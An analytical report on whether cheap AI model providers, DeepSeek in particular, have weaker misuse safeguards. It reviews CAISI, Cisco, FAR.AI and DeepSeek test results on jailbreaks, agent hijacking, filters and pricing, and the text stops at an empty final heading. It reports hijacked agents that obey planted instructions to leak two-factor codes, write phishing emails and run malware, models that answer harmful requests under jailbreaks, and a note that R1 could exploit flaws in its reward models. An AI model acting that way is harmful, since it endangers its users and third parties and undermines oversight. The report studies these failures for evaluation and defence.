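# Safeguard quality among low-cost AI model providers under price competition

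## Safeguards, their costs, and three meanings of a cheap model

Large language models are AI systems that write text and code, answer questions and, when deployed as agents, carry out tasks on a computer. A model that can help a chemist or a security engineer can also help someone who plans harm, so the companies that build and run these models add safeguards. Some safeguards are trained into the model so that it declines dangerous requests, and others operate outside the model to catch misuse. Safeguards cost money, and model companies compete hard on price. This raises the question of whether cheaper models and providers have weaker protections against misuse and, if so, whether price competition is the reason.

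In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for low prices, with models from the US companies OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The US reference models answered 8%. Whether DeepSeek was the cheaper option depends on how one measures cost, because one of the US models in the same evaluation matched the performance of DeepSeek's best model for 35% less money on average.

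### The layers of protection

The four most important layers of safeguards are refusal training, classifiers, abuse monitoring and identity checks. They differ in who pays for them and in what happens to them when a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose weights (trained parameters) are published so that anyone can download and run it.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. After the model has learned from a vast body of text, the developer trains it further on example answers and human feedback. Adversarial training, in which developers build jailbreaks themselves and train the model to withstand them, is almost universal among the most advanced models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts. The developer pays for staff and computing mostly before launch, and a refusal then adds almost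 nothing to the cost of serving a request.

Refusal training is a model-level safeguard because refusals are stored in the weights and travel with every copy. Anyone with a copy can also train the refusals out of it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, states that determined attackers could do this and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Filtering hazardous material out of the text a model first learns from holds up better. OpenAI did this for the gpt-oss models, with a focus on dangerous biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the advantage at ten times over defences added after training, though filtering may also remove some useful knowledge from the model.

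A classifier is a separate model that screens requests, answers or both, and blocks what it recognises as harmful. Whoever runs the service pays for it on every request, since it has to read the traffic. It is a system-level safeguard that runs on the provider's servers, outside the weights, so a person who downloads the model does not get it. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI warned developers that they might need to add their own safeguards to match the protections around the models it serves itself. This is also why it called the document a model card and not a system card.

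Abuse monitoring means watching accounts and traffic, then warning, restricting or banning users. It can pick up patterns that no single request reveals. The company that holds the accounts pays for this, mostly in staff costs, and loses the customers it bans. Some of those customers are harmless, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that enforcement can hinder useful safety research. A developer cannot monitor people who download a model and run it on their own machines, because their use sends the developer no traffic. This is one reason people with sensitive data like open-weight models.

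Identity checks limit a model, or its riskier abilities, to customers the provider has verified. For example, the safety framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company, says it may open a risky system only to authorised users. The provider pays for the checks, customers face paperwork and delays, and some will go elsewhere. Open release also removes this safeguard, because anyone can download a copy of the model.

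A third-party host runs another developer's open-weight model and sells access to it. Unlike someone who downloads the weights for their own use, a host has accounts and traffic, so it could run classifiers, monitoring and identity checks. The weights come with none of these, and the host pays the full cost of adding them. The host may also not know which safeguards the developer built into the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed what developers of open-weight models document about five categories of safeguard. It found that they report little about most of them and generally nothing about resistance to tampering.

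### How testers measure safeguards

The basic measure is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. For example, CAISI measured it in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a test of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI wrote 30 requests about offensive hacking and gave each a plainly malicious purpose, because many hacking tasks are also legitimate defensive work. It sent the requests directly, then again with a jailbreak, using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks was most effective on each model. Other models graded the replies, and the compliance rate was the share they marked as fully compliant.

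Because a reply can comply and still be useless, CAISI also checked how much of the relevant detail each reply contained, using a separate rubric for every question. Jailbreaks often lowered the level of detail in GLM-5.2's replies. However, in biology CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer counts against a model as much as a detailed right one.

Refusing direct harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks are different properties. When the research organisation FAR.AI tested the 2026 model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for its *Security Stress Test*, the model refused every undisguised harmful request, yet low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. This is probably because plain harmful requests resemble one another, so developers can cover them with training examples, while jailbreaks keep changing. Developers need to see a specific failure before they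 can train against it, so resistance requires continued spending on people who hunt for new attacks. A company could get a perfect score on plain requests fairly cheaply without paying for that work. A customer who tries a few blunt questions would not notice, which makes safeguards close to what economists call a credence quality, a feature that buyers cannot judge even after use.

Results also depend on how many attempts attackers make. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers got past safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt independently had a 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Published success rates are therefore hard to compare without knowing how many attempts each one allowed.

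Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0% on all the tests above, but nobody would buy it. Over-refusal is a drawback of safeguards that affects honest customers first, and then the provider through lost sales. CAISI faced a similar problem when it measured what Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can do, and it used versions with the system-level safeguards off to reduce refusals. The public gets versions with them on. CAISI's assessment gives no over-refusal figure alongside its compliance rates, so readers cannot tell how much usefulness each model lost in achieving its score.

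### What counts as cheap

Providers charge per million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Buyers see this token price first, and it varies widely. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that analyse data, used models whose list prices on 6 October 2026 ranged from $0.40 to $50 per million output tokens.

The cost per solved task is what a user spends to get a task done, and it can rank models differently from list price. Many models write hidden "thinking" tokens before the visible answer, and the user pays for those too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight models on nine sets of tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a combined list price for input and output of $3.50, against $15.75 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but the whole workload cost $643 on Gemini 3 Flash and $527 on GPT-5.2. The model with the lower list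 price cost more to use in 21.8% of their comparisons, and *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports roughly one in three from a later version of the study. Chen and colleagues counted the cost of all answers, right or wrong. Dividing that cost by the number of correct answers can change the order again.

"Cheap" can also mean a low price for a given capability, measured as the least one can pay to reach a fixed level of performance. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that this price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Over the same period, the price of running the most capable models rose because those models were bigger and used more tokens.

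An example with invented numbers, which ignores input tokens, shows how the rankings can part ways. Two models each attempt the same 100 tasks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $1 | $5 |
| Tokens per attempt | 30,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost of 100 attempts | $3 | $4 |
| Tasks solved | 50 | 80 |
| Cost per solved task | $0.06 | $0.05 |

Model A is five times cheaper than Model B per token, but Model B is cheaper per solved task. The price for a given capability depends on how many tasks the buyer needs solved. A buyer who needs 50 pays $3 with Model A, while one who needs 75 has to pay $4 for Model B, because Model A does not solve that many.

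Real comparisons also give mixed results. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on tasks that both models solved. DeepSeek charged more for uncached input ($1.74 against $0.75 per million tokens) and less for output ($3.48 against $4.50). Its cost per solved task ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher, depending on the benchmark. On *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest at budgets below about $0.33 per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did better from there up to about $50, scoring 14.7 against DeepSeek's 12.4 at roughly $1.40 per attempt.

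Token price most directly affects which safeguards a provider can afford, because the cost of running a classifier also grows with the number of tokens it reads. For misuse, the price of a given capability probably matters more, since it shows how soon a capability that once required an expensive flagship model becomes available in a cheap one.

### Who sells cheap models

Some developers undercut their rivals. *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy economics of running models, compiled list prices from late April 2026 and found that three US developers charged about 3 to 30 times as much for output as at least four Chinese developers. The comparison does not adjust for differences in quality. The paper lists infrastructure, subsidies and exchange rates among the possible causes but does not settle on one. The cheaper developers train their own models and run their own services, so they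 control all four layers, at least until they publish the weights.

Leading companies also sell a budget tier, a smaller and cheaper model, alongside the flagship. In the list prices that Chen and colleagues used, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $6 against $30 for Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini cost $2.25 against $15.75 for GPT-5.2. These companies already have classifiers and staff who monitor accounts, so if a budget tier has weaker protection, the reason is more likely a product decision than a lack of resources.

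Hosts of an open-weight model start from the same published weights. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) reports that OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts, billed gpt-oss-120b at $0.17 to $0.60 per million output tokens. Gundlach and colleagues expect little markup over computing costs in this part of the market, because anyone can enter it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that for many models, the hosts' list prices cluster near the developer's own, while speed varies widely. Safeguards may well also vary among hosts that charge nearly the same price.

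### Cheapness, competition and open release

Discussions of cheap models tend to conflate three claims. One is the observational claim that cheap models have weaker safeguards than expensive ones. Checking it requires testing all the models in the same way and choosing which meaning of "cheap" to use. Even a very strong correlation between cheapness and weak safeguards would not establish the cause.

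The claim that price competition causes weak safeguards is much stronger, and it needs a mechanism. Suppose a classifier costs $0.05 per million tokens, again an invented figure. That is 0.1% of the price for a model that charges $50 per million tokens, and 12.5% for one that charges $0.40. A provider that has to match a rival's price cut has a reason to drop the classifier or to stop paying people to look for new jailbreaks. If this happens, providers should weaken their protections after price cuts, and the cheapest hosts of a model should run fewer layers of protection than the more expensive ones.

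The third claim is that cheap models have weaker safeguards for some other reason. An obvious candidate is open release, which removes classifiers, monitoring and identity checks whatever the model's price. Open release also affects the tests. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with no added filters, but tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models with their system-level safeguards on. It warned that tests through the developers' own services might give different results. CAISI's 2025 test also used locally run weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This method fairly shows what someone who runs the model at home gets, but it is a lopsided comparison of companies because it sets a model without filters against one with them. Other possible causes include a small safety staff or a different view of which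 requests are harmful.

Some comparisons can help separate these explanations. A gap between one company's budget and flagship models cannot come from who the developer is, because the developer is the same. Several hosts of the same weights share the refusal training, so any difference in protection must come from what each host adds or changes. Open release and price competition are harder to separate, because a developer may publish its weights to win users from rivals that charge more.

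## The US government's 2025 tests of DeepSeek

DeepSeek charged low prices and also published its models' weights, so either choice, or something else, could explain weak safeguards. The company became widely known in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek reportedly spent only around $6 million training it. Outside researchers tested R1's safeguards within two weeks of its release.

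### The first outside tests of R1

On 31 January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a jailbreak test of R1, which Fortune (2025) covered two days later. They drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection covering areas such as cybercrime and misinformation. A program then searched for a jailbreak for each request. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. People helped check the successful jailbreaks. According to Cisco, the program found a jailbreak for all 50 requests, and the assessment cost less than $50.

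SecurityWeek lists five other models in the comparison, from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The attack worked on 26% of requests for OpenAI's o1 and 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. But it also worked on 96% for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, according to Futurism, and a reader commenting on Cisco's post put the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4o at 86%. With 50 requests, 96% means 48 successes, two fewer than for R1. If two equally weak models refused two requests between them, both refusals would come from the same model about half the time. The test therefore shows that R1 was very weak, but not that it was weaker than Llama.

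Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's inexpensive training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Cisco's own comparison gives this little support. Meta spends heavily on AI, but its Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as R1. GPT-4o and o1 came from the same company but got very different results. One reader asked how confident Cisco was and suggested that DeepSeek had put little effort into safeguards. Cisco sells software that protects AI applications, and its post recommended that businesses use third-party protection. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with Cisco's explanation, but it does not affect the count of 50 out of 50.

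Results were more mixed in an academic comparison by Wu, Li and Ni (2025), *Security Assessment of DeepSeek and GPT Series Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, which ran seven kinds of attack over 510 harmful behaviours on DeepSeek models and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. DeepSeek held up fairly well against some attacks that software refines automatically, but much worse against handwritten prompts. GPT-4 Turbo was the most consistent. The handwritten prompts probably matter more for misuse, because anyone can copy them. Cisco's attack was also automated, but a difference in algorithms may explain why its result differed. One of the attacks that DeepSeek resisted was a version of an older Cisco method, and Cisco described its new algorithm as more capable.

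Wu and colleagues attributed DeepSeek's weakness to its mixture-of-experts design, which saves computing by activating only a few of the model's many subnetworks, called experts, for each piece of text. They argued that harmful prompts can reach experts that safety training barely affected. If so, the design that lowers the model's running costs would also make it easier to attack. But they compared finished models, which also differ in training data, refusal training and developer, so their test cannot isolate the effect of the design. OpenAI has also not published GPT-4's architecture, so treating it as the contrasting "dense" model is partly an assumption.

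### What CAISI tested and found

CAISI published its evaluation on 30 September 2025. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, it was the first comprehensive assessment of DeepSeek against leading US models by a government agency. CAISI tested R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1, which DeepSeek released in August. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

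Only the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss can have been run locally, although TechRepublic describes the whole evaluation as using locally run weights. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or Opus 4, so CAISI must have used them through a hosted service, presumably with that service's filters on.

In the jailbreak test, R1-0528 was the most secure DeepSeek model, yet it complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. TechRepublic reports rates of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the US models under public jailbreak prompts. These figures differ slightly from NIST's, probably because the prompts were different, but the gap is about the same size. DeepSeek's models helped with most of the malicious requests in areas including harmful biology, hacking and cybercrime.

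CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker puts malicious instructions into data that an AI agent may read, which can lead the agent to take harmful actions its user never asked for. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents built on GPT-5 and Opus 4. NIST reported that hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details, all in a simulated environment.

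Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* and TechRepublic give some of the individual rates behind these averages, along with results on two performance benchmarks.

| Test | DeepSeek | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% (reference models) |
| Hijacked agent tried to leak two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
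| Hijacked agent wrote phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading model) |
| Hacking exercises solved (Cybench) | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
| Software problems solved (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 63% to 67% |

The individual rates are more informative than the 12-fold ratio, which depends heavily on the small US rate. If a US model's rate fell from 4% to 2%, the ratio would double even if DeepSeek's rate stayed the same.

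Jailbreaks and hijacking also hurt different people. A jailbreak helps a user harm someone else and may not harm the paying customer, whereas a hijacked agent hands over that customer's passwords. A developer that saved money only on protections its customers do not value would neglect jailbreak protection but still work on preventing hijacking. DeepSeek did badly on both, which looks more like general neglect. But the evidence is weak, because many customers would not have tested for hijacking either.

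The report's most useful comparison is with gpt-oss, which is open-weight like DeepSeek's models. CAISI found that gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model and, unlike them, did not help with most malicious requests under the well-known jailbreak. So open release alone cannot explain DeepSeek's results. The gpt-oss models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which counts against Wu and colleagues' explanation. They are inexpensive too. The highest OpenRouter price given earlier for gpt-oss-120b, $0.60 per million output tokens, is well below the $1.68 that Vals AI's *DeepSeek V3.1* lists for DeepSeek's model. The two prices are from different dates, but the comparison suggests that a model can be cheap, open and much harder to jailbreak with a known prompt.

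However, OpenAI is not a low-cost developer, and it could fund gpt-oss's safety training with money it earned elsewhere. The comparison shows that a cheap model can have decent refusal training, but not that a company competing on low prices would choose to pay for it.

DeepSeek's lower performance limited the harm from its weak safeguards in 2025. V3.1 solved 40% of the Cybench exercises and GPT-5 solved 74%, so a person who jailbroke V3.1 for help with hacking would have got a less capable assistant. This limit will last only as long as DeepSeek's models stay behind.

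### The cost comparison

CAISI found that GPT-5 mini, OpenAI's budget model, performed similarly to V3.1, DeepSeek's best model, on the 13 performance benchmarks and cost 35% less on average. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI explained that it paired the two models to match their performance and acknowledged that the costs were not perfectly comparable. The 35% figure included retries and tool calls, so it is closer to the cost per solved task than to the token price.

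The list prices help to explain how this could happen. V3.1 cost $0.56 per million input tokens and $1.68 per million output tokens. GPT-5 mini cost $0.25 and $2.00, according to LLM Stats' *DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale vs GPT-5 mini Comparison*. If both models used the same number of tokens, GPT-5 mini would be cheaper for any task with more than about 1.03 input tokens per output token.

The table below shows the dollar cost of one million output tokens plus the input that goes with them. These figures are illustrative. They use list prices rather than CAISI's method and ignore the discounts that providers give on repeated input. The last column shows a later DeepSeek model, which LLM Stats lists at $0.28 for input and $0.42 for output.

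| Input tokens per output token | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1.74 | $2.03 | $0.45 |
| 1 | $2.24 | $2.25 | $0.70 |
| 10 | $7.28 | $4.50 | $3.22 |

AI agents read a lot because they reread their instructions, files and earlier steps. At ten input tokens per output token, GPT-5 mini costs 38% less than V3.1, which is close to CAISI's average. V3.1 is cheaper on tasks that are mostly writing. The average over 13 benchmarks therefore depends partly on how many of them involve long inputs.

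The finding also soon went out of date. Tom's Hardware noted that CAISI's tests left out V3.2, which DeepSeek had just released. At the V3.2-Speciale prices, DeepSeek is cheaper in every row of the table, and GPT-5 mini would be cheaper only on tasks with more than about 50 input tokens per output token. Token counts differ between models, so this does not settle the cost per solved task. But in 2026 NIST reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. In August 2026, the research firm Artificial Analysis found V4-Flash the cheapest well-known model to run through its tests, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run*.

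In September 2025, a developer with much stronger safeguards also sold the cheaper model for a given level of performance. This is good evidence that strong protection does not have to make a model expensive. It is weaker evidence about GPT-5 mini's own safeguards, because NIST's summary gives one jailbreak rate for the US models as a group and compares DeepSeek's hijacking rates with those of GPT-5 and Opus 4. It also does not settle whether budget models are as well protected as flagships from the same company.

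Use of DeepSeek's models grew despite their weak safeguards. Downloads rose nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's report, although Cisco's result had been public for most of that time. V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the US open-weight model CAISI used as a baseline. The usage figures don't show why people chose DeepSeek. Users may have been attracted by the low list price, wanted a model they could modify, or been trying it out.

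### Objections to the report

The report had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems". In the press release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the report would build support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

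The brief clearly affected which company CAISI tested and how the department presented the results. For example, the claim that DeepSeek lagged on cost rested on a comparison with a single budget model. There is less reason to think the brief distorted the measurements. Cisco, which had no such mandate, had already found R1 easy to jailbreak in January, and CAISI later published the V4 Pro cost result, which was favourable to DeepSeek.

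The most detailed reply came from Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, which called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford acknowledges that he has a stake in the argument, because he makes "uncensored" models, which have the refusals trained out. He does not dispute that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than US models with heavy safety training. He objects mainly to the conclusions CAISI drew from this.

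Hartford objects that CAISI blurred together different ways of using DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own app sends users' data to servers in China, but the data stays on their machine if they run the weights at home. This is a fair point about privacy and national security, but it does little to weaken the hijacking result, because an agent running on a company's own computers can still read a malicious instruction and send out a password. Hartford also stresses that CAISI found no backdoors or spyware in the weights. NIST's summary lists three security and censorship findings, and none is of a backdoor or spyware.

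He also argues that CAISI should have tested other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, which would have shown that open models are generally weak. He overlooks that CAISI did test one, gpt-oss, which did better than DeepSeek's models. Elsewhere in the essay he calls gpt-oss-120b "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but gives no test results. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a later study by Cisco researchers, partly supports his broader point. It tested eight open-weight models, including V3.1, Llama 3.3 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, and found them highly vulnerable, especially to attacks spread over several messages, which succeeded 2 to 10 times as often as single-message attacks. So gpt-oss resists one well-known jailbreak better than DeepSeek's models do, but this does not make it secure against attacks over several messages.

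Hartford's complaint about private benchmarks is partly right, because outsiders cannot reproduce results on tests that only CAISI holds. But private tests are also harder to game, since developers can train their models on public ones. He is wrong that CAISI gave no method for its cost figures. CAISI defined its token accounting in an appendix to the report and still referred to that appendix in its 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro.

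A more serious problem is that the models ran in different ways. Filters on the US companies' servers probably helped keep their rate down to 8%. Such filters can make a large difference. When testers sent plain harmful requests to the services covered in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the services rejected most of the biological requests before the model produced any text. A fairer comparison of companies would have tested DeepSeek through its own service as well. Later evidence suggests that this might not have helped DeepSeek much, since low-skill attackers in the *Security Stress Test* succeeded almost every time through that service. For downloadable models, a fairer comparison is between DeepSeek and gpt-oss, and the gap remained in that comparison.

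CAISI also used jailbreaks that were already public, so the test partly measured how well each company kept up with known attacks. This is reasonable to measure because most people who want to misuse a model will start with a prompt they can copy. But the 8% figure does not mean that the US models would withstand new attacks or a persistent user. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office bypassed the safeguards of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini with common techniques, according to the agency's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

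### Why DeepSeek's safeguards were weak

None of these tests looked inside DeepSeek. They measured what its models did, and several different causes could produce the same compliance rate.

Hartford's explanation is that DeepSeek spent less on safety training, which he calls a resource issue. This is plausible, but he gives no figure for what DeepSeek spent. A lack of resources is also not quite the same as price competition, because a company with a small safety team might have weak safeguards whatever it charged, and a rich company might drop its safeguards to match a rival's price cut.

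The technical explanations look weaker. The evidence from gpt-oss counts against them, and so does DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a modified version of R1 that the Chinese company Huawei produced with Zhejiang University. Its makers say it blocks nearly all common threats, according to TechRepublic. If so, neither R1's architecture nor its reasoning training ruled out better safeguards, and DeepSeek could have added them. The order of the releases also suggests that safeguards were not a priority. V3.1 came out about three months after R1-0528 and was DeepSeek's best-performing model, but it was less secure.

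Another possibility is that DeepSeek focused on what its government required. CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. TechRepublic notes that these patterns appeared when the weights ran locally, so they come from the model rather than a filter on DeepSeek's servers. If DeepSeek trained them in deliberately, it could shape what its models would say, and it did so more for political topics than for requests about malware. But Hartford points out that a model trained on Chinese text will reflect Chinese views anyway, and the tests cannot distinguish this effect from deliberate training.

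R1 was already fully jailbreakable at launch, so the price cuts that followed cannot have caused the weakness. DeepSeek may still have skipped safety work to launch at a low price. Checking this would require knowing how much DeepSeek spent on safeguards, or whether they got worse as its prices fell. DeepSeek's prices are now well below those of 2025, and Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that its latest model has stronger safety controls than earlier ones, though gaps remain.

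## DeepSeek's safeguards from late 2025 to late 2026

If price competition erodes safeguards, DeepSeek's should have weakened as its models became cheaper relative to US ones. We can track them through the results DeepSeek published for its own safeguards in September 2025 and outside groups' tests of its newer models during 2026.

### DeepSeek's own tests of R1

In September 2025, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025). Its supplement includes a safety report with results for the model alone and for the model with the "risk control system" that DeepSeek runs on its own service.

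After each exchange, the system compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base as R1, together with eleven safety standards. V3 checks whether the conversation breaks any of them, and the system can then withdraw the answer. Because V3 checks only flagged conversations, the running cost should be low, although DeepSeek gave no figure. The standards cover weapons, hacking and self-harm. They also require answers to comply with local policies and forbid advice on bypassing network restrictions, which fits the idea that DeepSeek concentrated on what its government required.

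For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 sensitive topics and translated them into English, for 1,120 in total. It then randomly combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the replies into unsafe answers, safe answers and refusals, and its labels matched those of human judges on more than 95% of a sample. The table shows the results as percentages of all replies.

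| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Refused, plain questions | Refused, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 85.9 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5 | 4.3 | 27.3 | 87.3 |
| V3 alone | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3 | 2.3 | 25.4 | 46.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 3.6 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 17.1 | 57.3 |
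| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 50.4 | 79.8 |

Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of the jailbroken questions, close to the 94% that CAISI reported for R1-0528 later the same month. With the filter, the rate fell to 4.3%, lower than for any of the US models. DeepSeek's figures support the complaint that CAISI compared filtered US models with unfiltered DeepSeek models. They also show that DeepSeek knew how unsafe R1 was on its own. It advised developers who serve R1 to add a similar filter.

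V3 has the same mixture-of-experts design as R1, but jailbreaks got unsafe answers from it only 36.4% of the time. The design therefore cannot explain R1's weakness, and the cause more likely lies in the later training that turned the base model into R1. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe for that training. It used them to train a separate model that scores answers, and R1 then earned higher rewards for safe ones. But DeepSeek applied these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that more steps could lead R1 to exploit flaws in the scoring models. If each step used 32 questions, as in an earlier stage, R1 saw at most 12,800 questions in those steps, and only some of them concerned safety. The limit had a technical reason, so it is not evidence that DeepSeek cut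 safety training to save money.

Outsiders cannot work out what this training cost. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which scores developers on what they disclose, gave DeepSeek no points for disclosure of who produces its human-made data or how it pays them. DeepSeek says it filters hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible infringement out of its raw training text. It does not list dangerous biology, which OpenAI filtered out for gpt-oss.

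DeepSeek's test is also an incomplete measure of misuse. Each topic got 40 questions, so marriage ethics counted as much as cybercrime. Chemical and biological weapons had no topic of their own. The filter raised R1's refusal rate on plain questions from 5.6% to 27.3%. DeepSeek preferred safe answers that explain the risk over flat refusals, so by its own standard the filter made the service less useful.

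The company also ran R1 on HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests that Cisco had used. R1 scored 35 out of 100 for safety without the filter and 89.3 with it. DeepSeek blamed the low score on copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. That may explain some failures on HarmBench, but not the 85.9% in DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, which covered 28 topics. Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek's models in Chinese and English and also found significant weaknesses across several kinds of risk.

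### V4 Pro under attack

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and FAR.AI published its *Security Stress Test* on 11 May. V4 Pro gave no unsafe answers to undisguised requests, while R1 had answered 25.2% of plain questions unsafely. This looks like progress, although the questions were different.

However, the jailbreaks that defeated it were easy to use. *Security Stress Test* reports that none of the three needed machine learning expertise or a local copy of the model, and that they worked in every area tested, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to the model. One attack took about 15 minutes of effort, required only sending the model a message, and worked on every request. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes, used extra developer controls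 in the API, and each worked on 99.6% of requests.

Someone had already posted the 15-minute attack on social media for V3.2, V4 Pro's predecessor, and it worked on V4 Pro unchanged. When jailbroken, V4 Pro kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas GLM-5.2's replies often lost detail.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 4.3% in DeepSeek's own report. DeepSeek may apply its risk control to its chat app but not its API. The company described a system that withdraws conversations after they happen, which suits a chat app better than an API. DeepSeek also tested with jailbreaks drawn at random from a large collection, while FAR.AI used three strong ones. DeepSeek may also have changed the filter between the two tests. Whichever explanation is right, a low-skill attacker with API access faced almost no effective safeguard in May 2026.

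### V4 Pro's capability and price

FAR.AI's result mattered more than the R1 tests because V4 Pro was more capable than R1. In an evaluation published on 1 May 2026, CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. It still trailed the best US models in hacking, solving 32% of a set of difficult exercises compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

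V4 Pro was also cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini for the comparison because every other US model either performed much worse or cost much more per token. The cost gap varied widely between benchmarks, partly because of the price of repeated input.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
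| Repeated (cached) input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

DeepSeek charged about a fifth as much as OpenAI for input that the service had already processed. Suppose an agent reads ten million tokens and writes one million. If all the input is new, this costs $20.88 on DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $12.00 on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. If 90% of the input is repeated, it costs $5.35 on V4 Pro and $5.93 on GPT-5.4 mini. Agents reread a lot of input, so this discount can decide which model is cheaper.

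CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro covers capability and cost but not safeguards, so it gives no compliance rate to compare with the 94% for R1-0528. FAR.AI's figures come from different requests and attacks. The change in jailbreak resistance between R1 and V4 Pro is therefore uncertain, but both results are close to total failure.

### Agent behaviour in V4.1 Flash

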